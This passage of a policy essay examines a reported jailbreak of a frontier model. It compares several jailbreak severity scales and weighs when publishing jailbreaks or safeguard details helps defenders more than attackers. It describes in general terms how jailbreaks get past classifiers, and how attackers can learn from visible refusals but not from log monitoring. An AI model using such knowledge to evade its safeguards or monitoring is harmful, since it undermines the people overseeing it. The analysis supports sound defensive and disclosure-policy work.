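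Others took sides without having seen the paper. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but not uniquely good. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the paper. The letter therefore shows how much defenders valued the models, but it isn't evidence of what Amazon found. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called the jailbreak minor at most, but conceded that this judgement rested on very limited knowledge. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi denied that there had been a jailbreak, though he thought the White House needed the power to take such a model offline if it had a good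 reason.

Because so little evidence could be shared, officials had to decide whom to believe. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a political opponent. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the story shows how easily people debating severity can start arguing about each other instead.

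The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argued that the extra false alarms had proved her right. She added that most of the organisations these false alarms affect will never qualify for Mythos 5. She was too pessimistic about the technique, since Anthropic did block it, but she was right that blocking it would hinder defenders.

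### Criteria without numbers

The company and the government had no scale for severity that both accepted, though scoring systems existed before the suspension. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, describes one that counts how many models and companies a jailbreak affects and considers how easily someone could adapt it to new purposes. In September 2025, also before the suspension, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute listed how to judge severity among the questions that needed research, especially when nobody knows how the model will be used, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

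CNAS proposed four criteria on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. It wanted government agencies to do the grading, as part of a standing process for jailbreak incidents.

*Universality* is the range of requests the jailbreak works on, from a single prompt to many prompts in several domains. *Depth* is the kind of interaction it keeps working in, whether one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out on its own as an agent. *Unlocks* is the danger of what the model then provides, from harmless or already available content to content that enables severe harm otherwise out of reach. *Diffusion* is the number of people who can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. It is lowest when one sophisticated team has the technique and highest when someone has posted a ready-made prompt.

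Depth is the criterion that the later industry scales lack. It matters for hacking because an intrusion usually takes many steps, and a jailbreak that stops working after the first answer leaves the attacker to do the rest. UK AISI, for example, spent much longer extending its Fable 5 jailbreak to agentic tasks than finding it.

CNAS gave no scores and no rule for combining the criteria. Two officials could apply the criteria to the same jailbreak and still disagree about whether it was serious enough to suspend a model.

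### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic outlined its own severity scale when it announced the return of Fable 5, and said it was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A fuller draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), followed within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, says the scale is meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks when users get past a model's restrictions. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

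*Capability gain* is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information he already has, such as vulnerability scanners, public attack software and other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a human expert's work or greatly speeds it up, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score. If the model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those two.

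*Breadth* is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that a technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Breadth matters partly because most attacks have several stages, and a broad technique is more likely to help with all of them.

*Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, assuming the attacker already has the technique. Skill here means skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak could therefore help expert hackers a great deal and still score low here, because only an expert in prompting could make it work.

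*Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be, gets the full score.

The grader adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Graders may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak produced something dangerous in itself, the developer has no prospect of a fix, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unpatched flaw.

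By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's technique would have been graded CJS-0, because other available models could do everything in the report. With the scale, both sides would have known to start by giving the same code to other models. The scale would not have settled the June dispute, though, since officials could still have rejected the comparison or asked about the other companies' findings.

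Anthropic also wants the grade to determine how fast it responds. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. For this class, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

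In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Like Anthropic's draft, it covers attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards (Kumari, *Explained*). *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the ratings before then. The details below come from the same article.

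Graders score four components from 0 to 3. The first two make up the jailbreak's severity and the other two its likelihood.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
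| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can set off an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The two halves together give a final rating between low and critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The table below uses invented scores to show why a simple total would be a poor guide to severity.

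| Jailbreak | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Simple total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives experts new abilities, but is hard to find | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Slightly better than existing tools, and already public | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The second jailbreak looks worse when the component scores are simply added up, although it adds little to what attackers can already do. If the capability gain score capped the overall rating, the second jailbreak couldn't reach the top rating, however easy it was to use. Anthropic's draft applies such a cap only when the capability gain score is zero.

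The Forum's framework otherwise closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware noted the similarity but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the framework. Anthropic's involvement is plausible because the company and the three partners it named are all members of the Frontier Model Forum, along with Meta and OpenAI.

Anthropic and the Forum define the largest capability gain differently. Anthropic compares the output with a human expert's work, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. The Forum's definition can lead to conflicting ratings for weak models. A jailbreak might remove every safeguard from a small, old model, which would earn a 3, but offer nothing that attackers lack, which would earn a 0. The rating would presumably be 0, since the Forum regards a jailbreak without any gain as outside the purpose of its ratings.

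The Forum still wants developers to deal with jailbreaks that score zero, using their ordinary policies and the usual ratings for software vulnerabilities. For example, a jailbreak might get a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak scores zero unless it makes the attack better than what attackers can buy.

### Log4Shell before and after

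Anthropic illustrates the effect of the baseline with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of Java programs used to record events, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic grades this twice, once as if it happened in December 2021, when it assumes no other tool or model could find the flaw, and once as if it happened today. The table adds invented details to the example: the technique finds only this vulnerability, it works on the first try, and its discoverer has told only the developer.

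| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, because nothing else finds the flaw | Zero, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | Zero, because it finds one vulnerability | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | High | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Zero, because a trusted reporter kept it secret | Not scored |
| Result | A level based on the total, which graders may raise | CJS-0 |

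The model does the same thing in both columns. The Forum's rating would also fall to zero, and under CNAS's criteria the jailbreak would now unlock something already available instead of something otherwise out of reach.

The 2021 column also shows why graders need to be able to raise a jailbreak's severity level. Two of the four scores are zero, which keeps the total down, even though the jailbreak has produced a way into servers around the world. Anthropic's example of output dangerous enough to justify a higher level is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, and Log4Shell fits that description well.

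In the weeks after Log4Shell became public, attackers exploited it on a huge scale while many organisations had yet to install the patch. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have scored close to zero by then, because free scanners could find it too. The scale grades what a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, not how dangerous the vulnerability is, so a CJS-0 rating would not have meant that the flaw was harmless.

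### A baseline that other companies control

A jailbreak's grade can fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak, if a competitor releases a model that can do the same thing. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* described the choice of baseline as an open question that common industry practices might help answer.

Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum now both deliberately let the baseline move, because blocking what anyone can get elsewhere hardly affects attackers. The Forum has also noted that today's advanced capability may become commonplace defensive practice. That is reassuring only if defenders adopt the new tools as quickly as attackers do. Otherwise, every jailbreak in an industry could score zero even as attacks became steadily easier.

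The Fable 5 case shows that the date of the comparison can matter. Kimi K2.7 is the only open-weight model on which Anthropic tried Amazon's vulnerabilities. AI Central reports that its developer released Kimi K2.7-Code within a day of the export-control order. If that was the version Anthropic tested, the strongest item in the baseline was not available when Jassy made his call. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were available, but both have their own safeguards. The conclusion probably still holds, because even Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the exploit demonstration. Still, a grade would be easier to check if it came with a date and a list of the models compared.

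It is also unclear whether the baseline should include other models that the same jailbreak works on. If one technique unlocked expert-level hacking in the best models of four companies, each company could point to the other three and say that its own jailbroken model adds nothing to what attackers can already get. Anthropic's description of capability gain allows this reading, which would make the most widespread jailbreaks look the least serious. 0DIN's system avoids the problem by giving a jailbreak a higher score when it affects more models. It would be simpler to compare the jailbroken model only with tools that work without the technique being graded.

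Comparisons also take time. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic and its partners spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence, while the government issued its order less than a day after Jassy's call. In an emergency, officials may have to act on a provisional grade.

### Developers grading themselves

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has reasons to grade them low, since a high grade can lead to lost sales, bad publicity and, after June 2026, a government order. FAR.AI's disputes with developers over the severity of its findings are consistent with this incentive.

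Anthropic's ban on lowering the provisional level prevents managers from overruling a worrying total, but the company has already chosen the scores behind it. The simplest way to get a low grade is to score capability gain at zero, which ends the process before anyone looks at the other axes. That score depends on which models the company compares, which tasks it gives them, and how hard it tries to get good results from them.

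Judgements about a jailbreak's breadth are similarly open to interpretation. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It evidently didn't count UK AISI's jailbreak, perhaps because it worked on only a few kinds of request, but outsiders can't check whether that was the reason.

Handing the grading to the Forum would not remove the conflict of interest. The Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit, and its members are the companies whose jailbreaks it would grade. Techzine similarly accused Anthropic of trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry. But the Forum's members also compete with each other, which reduces the risk of lenient grades because a company has little reason to favor a rival. Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak to the government and then helped Anthropic draft the scale. However, a company might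 exaggerate a competitor's flaw.

Anthropic says it will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. CNAS would go further and have government agencies reproduce each jailbreak and judge its severity themselves. That would take the decision away from the companies, but the government can have its own interests, as the Axios report about Moussouris suggests. A published scale helps in either case, because the grader has to score each axis and critics can dispute a particular score.

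### How publication changes the grade

A technique that one trusted person keeps secret scores zero for discoverability on Anthropic's scale. If that person posts it online, it gets the full score. A researcher can therefore raise the grade of her own finding by publishing it, although the model and the technique are unchanged.

Scoring a jailbreak higher once it is public makes sense as a measure of present danger, since more attackers can then use it. But while the jailbreak is secret, the developer can use the low score as an excuse to postpone the fix, and once it is public, the developer can blame the researcher for the high score. A researcher whom the developer ignores has an incentive to publish, or threaten to, because doing so would move her report up the queue.

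Under Anthropic's wording, some jailbreaks also qualify for two scores at once. A technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Amazon's technique was simple and Amazon reported it privately, so it seems to qualify for both. The higher score is more sensible, since other people can find a simple technique whether or not Amazon stays silent. The Forum's version largely avoids the contradiction. As Tom's Hardware describes it, a zero depends on the money, access or equipment an attacker would need to find the technique, not on who is keeping it secret.

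Software security handles this more cleanly by keeping severity separate from likelihood. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. The last of these estimates how likely attackers are to use a vulnerability in the near future, and its estimate can change daily with new information while the CVSS severity score stays the same. The Forum calculates severity and likelihood separately but then adds them. If it reported both numbers, people could see whether a rating had risen because the jailbreak was worse than they had thought or only because someone had published it.

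### Biology

Neither industry scale covers biological or chemical weapons, although developers pay their largest jailbreak bounties for biology. CNAS's criteria apply to every domain, so a company that receives a biological jailbreak can use them to organise its thinking, but it still has to judge the danger by its own standards.

The four axes would probably also apply to pathogens, since an attacker who wants to make one also cares how much the jailbreak helps him, how many of his questions it covers, how hard it is to use and where he can get it. But capability gain would be much harder to measure. A tester can compare two models on software by giving both the same code and checking whether the vulnerabilities they report are real. Checking whether one model gives better advice on a pathogen than another may require laboratory work that nobody should do, so graders have to rely on experts'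 opinions and on tests with harmless substitutes.

Adding up scores also works less well for biology. Many cyberattacks do limited damage that the victims can repair, so a jailbreak that works on many targets is usually worse than one that works on a single one. In biology, one correct answer to a question that had stalled a skilled group could matter more than a hundred answers to a novice. A jailbreak that yielded only that answer would score low on breadth and, if the group kept it secret, on discoverability. Anthropic's provision for raising a level when a specific output is severe enough could cover this case, but the grade would then depend almost entirely on the graders' discretion.

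## Does publishing a flaw help defenders more than attackers?

A developer can learn of a jailbreak privately, grade it and patch it without telling the public, so publishing it is a separate decision. On security grounds alone, publication makes sense if it prevents more harm by helping people defend themselves than it causes by helping attackers. Both effects should be measured against a private report, because a developer that already has the jailbreak learns nothing new from its publication.

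### Swire's model

Many computer security experts believe that secrecy does not make a system secure, while soldiers learn that careless talk can help the enemy. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asked when each side is right. He sorted cases into four categories by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The examples in the table illustrate these categories.

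| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that everyone can already look up | Open source: program code that outside experts can check |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of a minefield | Information sharing: a warning about a weakness that many organisations share |

In computer security, disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers because attackers can try again. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft, compared two ways to guard a house. A pit covered with leaves may stop the first trespasser, but if he survives, he can tell others where it is. A high wall works even if everyone can see it. Secrecy therefore loses value as attackers repeat their attempts, learn from them and share what they learn.

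Swire imagined a program with 12 possible ways in, 11 of which make it freeze for good. A hacker with a single copy would be foolish to try, but a hacker with many copies can test all 12 and post online which one works.

Aitel (2004) objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list that attackers can run any program as often as they need to. Swire replied that they can't always do so if the program runs on someone else's system. Open and closed AI models differ in much the same way. Someone who has downloaded a model can test jailbreaks in private for as long as they like, but on a developer's servers each attempt leaves a record and may lead to the loss of their account.

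Even so, participants in Anthropic's public exercise had hundreds of thousands of exchanges with one guarded model, and attackers can learn which attempts failed when a classifier visibly blocks them. Hiding a defence on a hosted model therefore slows attackers' learning but doesn't stop it. Retraining can slow them further, much as the defender in Swire's example makes each attack resemble a first attack by filling in old pits and digging new ones.

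The model can help organise an argument but can't settle it, because two people who disagree about a jailbreak can give its variables different values. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model "semi-mathematical" because those variables are only high or low.

Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when many outsiders need the fix and nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers. That was true of Microsoft Outlook, which ran on millions of computers. For a jailbreak of hosted models, perhaps half a dozen companies need to act, and a finder or coordinator could tell them privately. In this respect, jailbreaks are closer to the military case than most software flaws are.

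### Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about AI

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake text. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew on that field, and one of two students who built their own copy of GPT-2 pointed out that software flaws often stay private for only about a month.

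Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought both sides had relied too heavily on comparisons with computer security. They asked whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other, in which case publication gives them little. They also asked whether attackers could use what they read, since an attack may require equipment or skills that a paper doesn't provide.

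Publication therefore matters most to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code widens the zone to include people with hardly any skill.

Shevlane and Dafoe also considered the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They thought researchers should ignore it and ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow.

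Publishing a flaw helps defenders only if they didn't already know about it, a good fix exists, and they can get the fix to everyone who needs it. These conditions can fail badly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and there was no simple fix short of giving up master keys. Similarly, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker against nuclear attack.

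Patches for software flaws often take only weeks to write, usually close the hole and can install automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

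They gave arguments but no measurements, and they were writing about new AI abilities, not ways past a model's safeguards. A fix for a hosted model reaches every user at once, but their other doubts still apply. The patch may be incomplete, and a harmful answer already released may help someone exploit a weakness the AI developer can't repair, such as people's lack of immunity to a new virus.

### What happened to software after disclosure

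In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used 14 honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. They recorded the traffic during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, then searched it for known signs of attacks on 328 vulnerabilities chosen at random from a public database.

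In each period a vulnerability was secret, published without a patch, or published and patched. A vulnerability counted as secret if nobody had announced it, though some attackers might already have known about it. The table shows how the number of attacks per computer per day changed, according to three analyses.

| Analysis | Publishing without a patch | Patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
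| Change over time, compared with other flaws | 0.74 more | 0.48 fewer |
| Regression that ignores the time since each event | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
| Regression that includes it | Sharp rise, then a decline | About 31 fewer, then a gradual rise |

All three analyses suggest that publishing before a patch attracts attackers, but their results differ on whether patching a known flaw reduces attacks. Arora and colleagues rely mainly on the last analysis, but its figure of 31 attacks a day is hard to reconcile with their raw averages, which were below one attack a day for every group. The 0.74 figure is also uncertain, because almost all of it comes from three of the eight comparisons between periods, each with a standard error about as large as the effect.

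These results are unstable mainly because attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities. Honeypots also mostly attract crude, automated attacks, and they record attempts rather than damage. The results are therefore better evidence for the direction of publication's effect than for its size.

Arora and colleagues also found that the first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published if a patch came out at the same time, but 40 days if there was no patch. They inferred that attackers learn from patches. Anthropic makes the same point about current software and gives it as a reason for blocking Fable 5 from automatically generating attack code.

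This should matter less for jailbreaks of hosted models. Attackers can't download the new classifier and compare it with the old one; they can only notice that some prompts have stopped working. They also can't exploit users who are slow to install the patch, which Arora and colleagues saw as the reason for attacking patched software.

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of Symantec Research Labs studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the public knows about it. They searched records from 11 million computers, whose owners had agreed to share data with the company, for malicious files that exploited flaws disclosed later. According to The Register (2012), they identified 18 zero-day attacks between 2008 and 2011, 11 of them previously undetected. eWeek reports that the attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and 312 days before it on average.

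After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Both sides of the debate can cite this study, because attackers had been exploiting these flaws for most of a year without defenders knowing, but disclosure then brought in far more attackers.

The 100,000 is the largest increase, not the average, and the 312 days applies only to flaws that attackers had already found, so neither number describes a typical flaw. The study can't show how many secret flaws went unattacked. It also didn't follow similar flaws that stayed secret, so it can't show how many attacks would have occurred without disclosure. The number of attacks is also a poor measure of harm, because a few early attacks on carefully chosen victims may do more damage than thousands of later ones against patched computers.

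*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares full disclosure with more limited kinds, which is closer to the choice a researcher faces. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more of the possible targets, but it didn't change the total volume of attacks. According to a summary from Temple University, the flaws were also useful to attackers for less time, though attacks were more intense during that time. The effect was greater when many other flaws were being disclosed, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. All the flaws studied had been disclosed in some form, so the comparison doesn't cover permanent secrecy.

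If the same pattern holds for jailbreaks, publishing one before the developer patches it shifts attacks to the period when they work best. Publishing it after the patch should do less harm than publishing a patched software flaw, provided the patch is broad and other developers have patched their models too.

### The existence, the technique and the prompt

Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, complained that Swire treated disclosure as all or nothing, when even supporters of disclosure don't want to reveal everything. Someone who publishes a jailbreak can announce only that it exists, describe the general technique, or release the working prompt. The table applies the factors from Shevlane and Dafoe to each choice.

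| What is published | Who gains before a patch | Who gains after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists | Governments and customers, who can ask questions; skilled attackers, slightly | The public, which can see how the developer responded |
| The general technique | Other developers; attackers skilled enough to rebuild it | Researchers and other developers; attackers who use unpatched models |
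| The working prompt | Almost any attacker | Testers; attackers who can adapt it or use it on another model |

News that a jailbreak exists has some value to attackers. An attacker who read that none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol might decide not to look for one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a later universal jailbreak that got that model to help with cyberattacks, and an attacker who reads this learns that a search can succeed. The attacker still has to carry out the search and pay for it, which is the expensive part for most attackers.

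Publishing a technique saves time for attackers who could have found it themselves, but only with effort. It also lets other developers test whether their own models have the same weakness. A good patch shifts the balance toward defenders, because the technique becomes less useful against the patched model while researchers can still study why it worked and whether variations get through. But attackers can still use it on any model whose developer hasn't reacted, and on every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

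Publishing the jailbreak prompt itself helps even attackers with no skill. Until the flaw is patched, anyone who sees the prompt can get a working jailbreak with almost no effort. Developers also need the prompt, because they can train a classifier on it, but they can receive it privately. Publishing it therefore adds little to the defence unless developers refuse to read private reports.

In 2016, a malicious program called Mirai took over internet-connected devices. Copycat versions appeared after its source code became public, SecurityWeek reports. A working attack prompt for an AI system is even easier to reuse, since an attacker only has to paste it.

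Some evidence suggests that criminals would take advantage of published flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons, explosives and planning attacks. They also write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. In 2025 Infosecurity Magazine described criminals as adept at getting past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude.

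These accounts are second-hand, and none links a criminal's jailbreak to a particular publication. The Boko Haram report is still worrying, because teaching passes a technique from people who can discover it to people who can't. Published techniques also remain useful. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by combining mostly public techniques. Some criminals therefore probably use published jailbreaks, though how many is unknown.

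### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

Secrecy is easiest to justify for jailbreaks that could help someone build biological weapons. Ordinary people can't protect themselves by reading about such a jailbreak, and a single answer might be enough help for a capable group. Only a few people can fix the model, so whoever finds the flaw can tell them privately. According to Arora and colleagues, Rescorla thought that even for ordinary software, the benefits of disclosing vulnerabilities didn't justify the drawbacks.

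Supporters of openness argue that secrecy keeps information from defenders more reliably than from attackers. The zero-day study provides real examples of attackers who knew about a flaw before defenders did. An opinion piece in SC Media argues that researchers would give the advantage back to adversaries if they stopped publishing, though it also warns against reckless disclosure. Private reporting works only if the developer acts, and xAI sent just an automated reply to a report about chemical weapons.

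Publicity can force a company to act. Arora and colleagues cite research finding that software vendors released patches sooner when flaws were disclosed early. A researcher who finds a jailbreak could apply some of that pressure without revealing the technique, by announcing that she had reported the jailbreak and how long the developer had taken to respond.

Nobody can check such an announcement. In the Fable 5 dispute, outsiders argued about a jailbreak that almost none of them had seen. When a claim comes without details, a researcher could exaggerate it or a company could dismiss it as exaggerated. The proposed clearinghouse could check such claims if both sides trusted it.

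The case for publishing is stronger once the developers have patched their models. Outside researchers can then test whether the patch covers a whole class of techniques or only the reported one, and developers who missed the original report can learn about the flaw. Defenders of secrecy can fairly answer that nobody knows when every affected model is safe, and that open models never will be. This is a reason to withhold the prompt for longer than the description. How long depends on the subject, and a trick that produces advice on pathogens may need a much longer delay than one that produces insults.

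The choice also depends on what attackers already have. If a jailbreak is circulating on social media, researchers protect very few people by keeping quiet about it, and a public warning may help developers who haven't noticed it. Swire would call this case the public domain. If one specialist team found the jailbreak after months of work, publication could give attackers a method they would otherwise have lacked for a long time.

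Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute endorsed public programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses, but listed how public and open they should be among the questions that still needed research, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Judging by the evidence from software, publishing a jailbreak prompt before a patch is the hardest choice to justify. Announcing that a jailbreak exists is usually much safer, and most of the disagreement is about publishing the technique.

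### Does describing a safeguard deter attackers?

Publishing a defence raises a different problem, because the same description can discourage an attacker or show him what to avoid. Swire's high wall deters people because they can see it and judge whether an attack is worth the trouble. In the same way, a developer that describes its classifiers and account checks may persuade an amateur to give up. But he may instead turn to a competitor with weaker defences, which he can find from a public ranking of models by security.

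Shevlane and Dafoe use "transferability" to mean how easily defensive knowledge can be used in attacks. Their example is Grover, a model built at the University of Washington to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. When its developers used a detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples. They gave this as one reason not to make a detector freely available.

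The same reasoning suggests that releasing a classifier is riskier than describing it. An attacker with his own copy could test millions of prompts without appearing in the developer's logs or losing an account. Every defence would then face the unlimited attempts that Aitel described. An attacker with only a description would still have to experiment on the live service.

Nearly everything about RSA, a widely used encryption system, can be public because its security relies on a secret key, which the owner can replace. Experts trust the method because it has survived years of attacks by people who knew how it worked. An AI classifier has no such key. Once an attacker has found requests that it misjudges, he can use them until the developer retrains it.

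Swire noted that secrecy would matter more in encryption if mathematicians broke the strong methods and there was nothing fundamentally secure to replace them. AI safeguards are already in roughly that position, so developers have a better argument for hiding a classifier's threshold or its known errors than a software company has for hiding the design of a login page.

That argument doesn't apply to everything about the safeguards. Anthropic has published a long list of which hacking requests Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block and which they should allow. An attacker could learn much of this by asking the model, and the list lets programmers tell whether a refusal is intended or a mistake. Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, and doesn't treat their exposure as a security risk.

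Attackers learn less from experience about monitoring than about refusals. Swire compared a pit, which becomes visible once someone falls in, with a hidden camera, which may record a hundred intruders without any of them finding it. A refusal is like the pit, while a program that reads the logs afterwards is more like the camera, so the developer can benefit from keeping the program's rules secret for a long time. If the developer later publishes a detailed account of how it caught someone, other attackers can work out what gave that person away.

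Companies may also hide safeguards for reasons that have little to do with attackers. In a 2001 draft, Swire predicted that companies with monopoly power will conceal more than is good for society. His follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates security motives from competitive ones. A developer might keep a good classifier secret to preserve an advantage over rivals, or a bad one to avoid losing customers. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, but they can ask what an attacker would gain from each detail. For example, an attacker would learn almost nothing about how to break a company's model from the number of jailbreak reports it received last year.

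## How long should a flaw stay private?

A researcher who reports a flaw privately and plans to publish it later must decide how long to wait. A longer embargo gives the developer more time to repair the flaw, but also gives attackers more time to find it themselves, and a developer under no pressure may delay the repair. Economists and security teams have studied this trade-off in software, where the usual embargo until 2026 was 90 days.

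### Why vendors patch late

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, asked when a flaw should become public if the vendor decides how quickly to patch it. In their economic model, a social planner, which could be a coordinator such as CERT/CC, chooses T, the day the flaw becomes public. The vendor then chooses τ, the day it releases a patch.

Two costs depend on these choices. C(τ) is the cost of making the patch, which rises if the vendor hurries. L(τ, T) is the loss users can expect from attacks. It grows slowly while the flaw is secret, because only attackers who find it themselves can use it, and much faster if day T arrives before a patch does. The vendor bears only a share of this loss, λ, for example through lost sales. The two sides therefore try to minimise different totals:

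vendor's cost = C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

society's cost = C(τ) + L(τ, T)

A vendor that waits another day to patch keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the damage, so it typically patches later than is best for society. The planner can correct this by shortening the protected period, since a vendor that misses the deadline faces heavier losses. Sometimes the vendor then releases the patch on the day the flaw is published.

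The numbers in the table are invented to show how this works. A patch ready on day τ costs $900,000 divided by τ. Users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and unpatched, and $10,000 a day while it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a tenth of these losses, and the patch protects all users at once.

| Flaw becomes public | Vendor patches on | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
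| Never | Day 95 | $9,500 | $95,000 | $104,500 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Day 10 | Day 30 | $30,000 | $210,000 | $240,000 |

A 90-day deadline changes little here, because the vendor would have patched on day 95 anyway. A 30-day deadline cuts the total by more than 40%. A 10-day deadline is worse than none. Even with the flaw public, the vendor would wait until day 30 to patch, because patching sooner would cost it more than it saved. Users would therefore spend 20 days exposed to a flaw that any attacker could read about.

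Arora and his co-authors also considered the quality of the patch and found that a longer protected period does not always improve it. In another version of their model, some users can protect themselves with a workaround before the patch arrives. The planner can then set an earlier disclosure date, though this may harm users who can't apply the workaround.

### Evidence that deadlines speed up patches

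Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured how public disclosure affects the speed of patching in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and the SecurityFocus database. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release the patch if the flaw was public. If that likelihood stayed constant over time, a patch that would otherwise take 100 days on average would take about 40.

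However, the published flaws are not a random sample. Some flaws become public because attackers are already using them, and those attacks would make the vendor patch faster even without an announcement. The effect is in the direction the economic model predicts, but its size is less certain.

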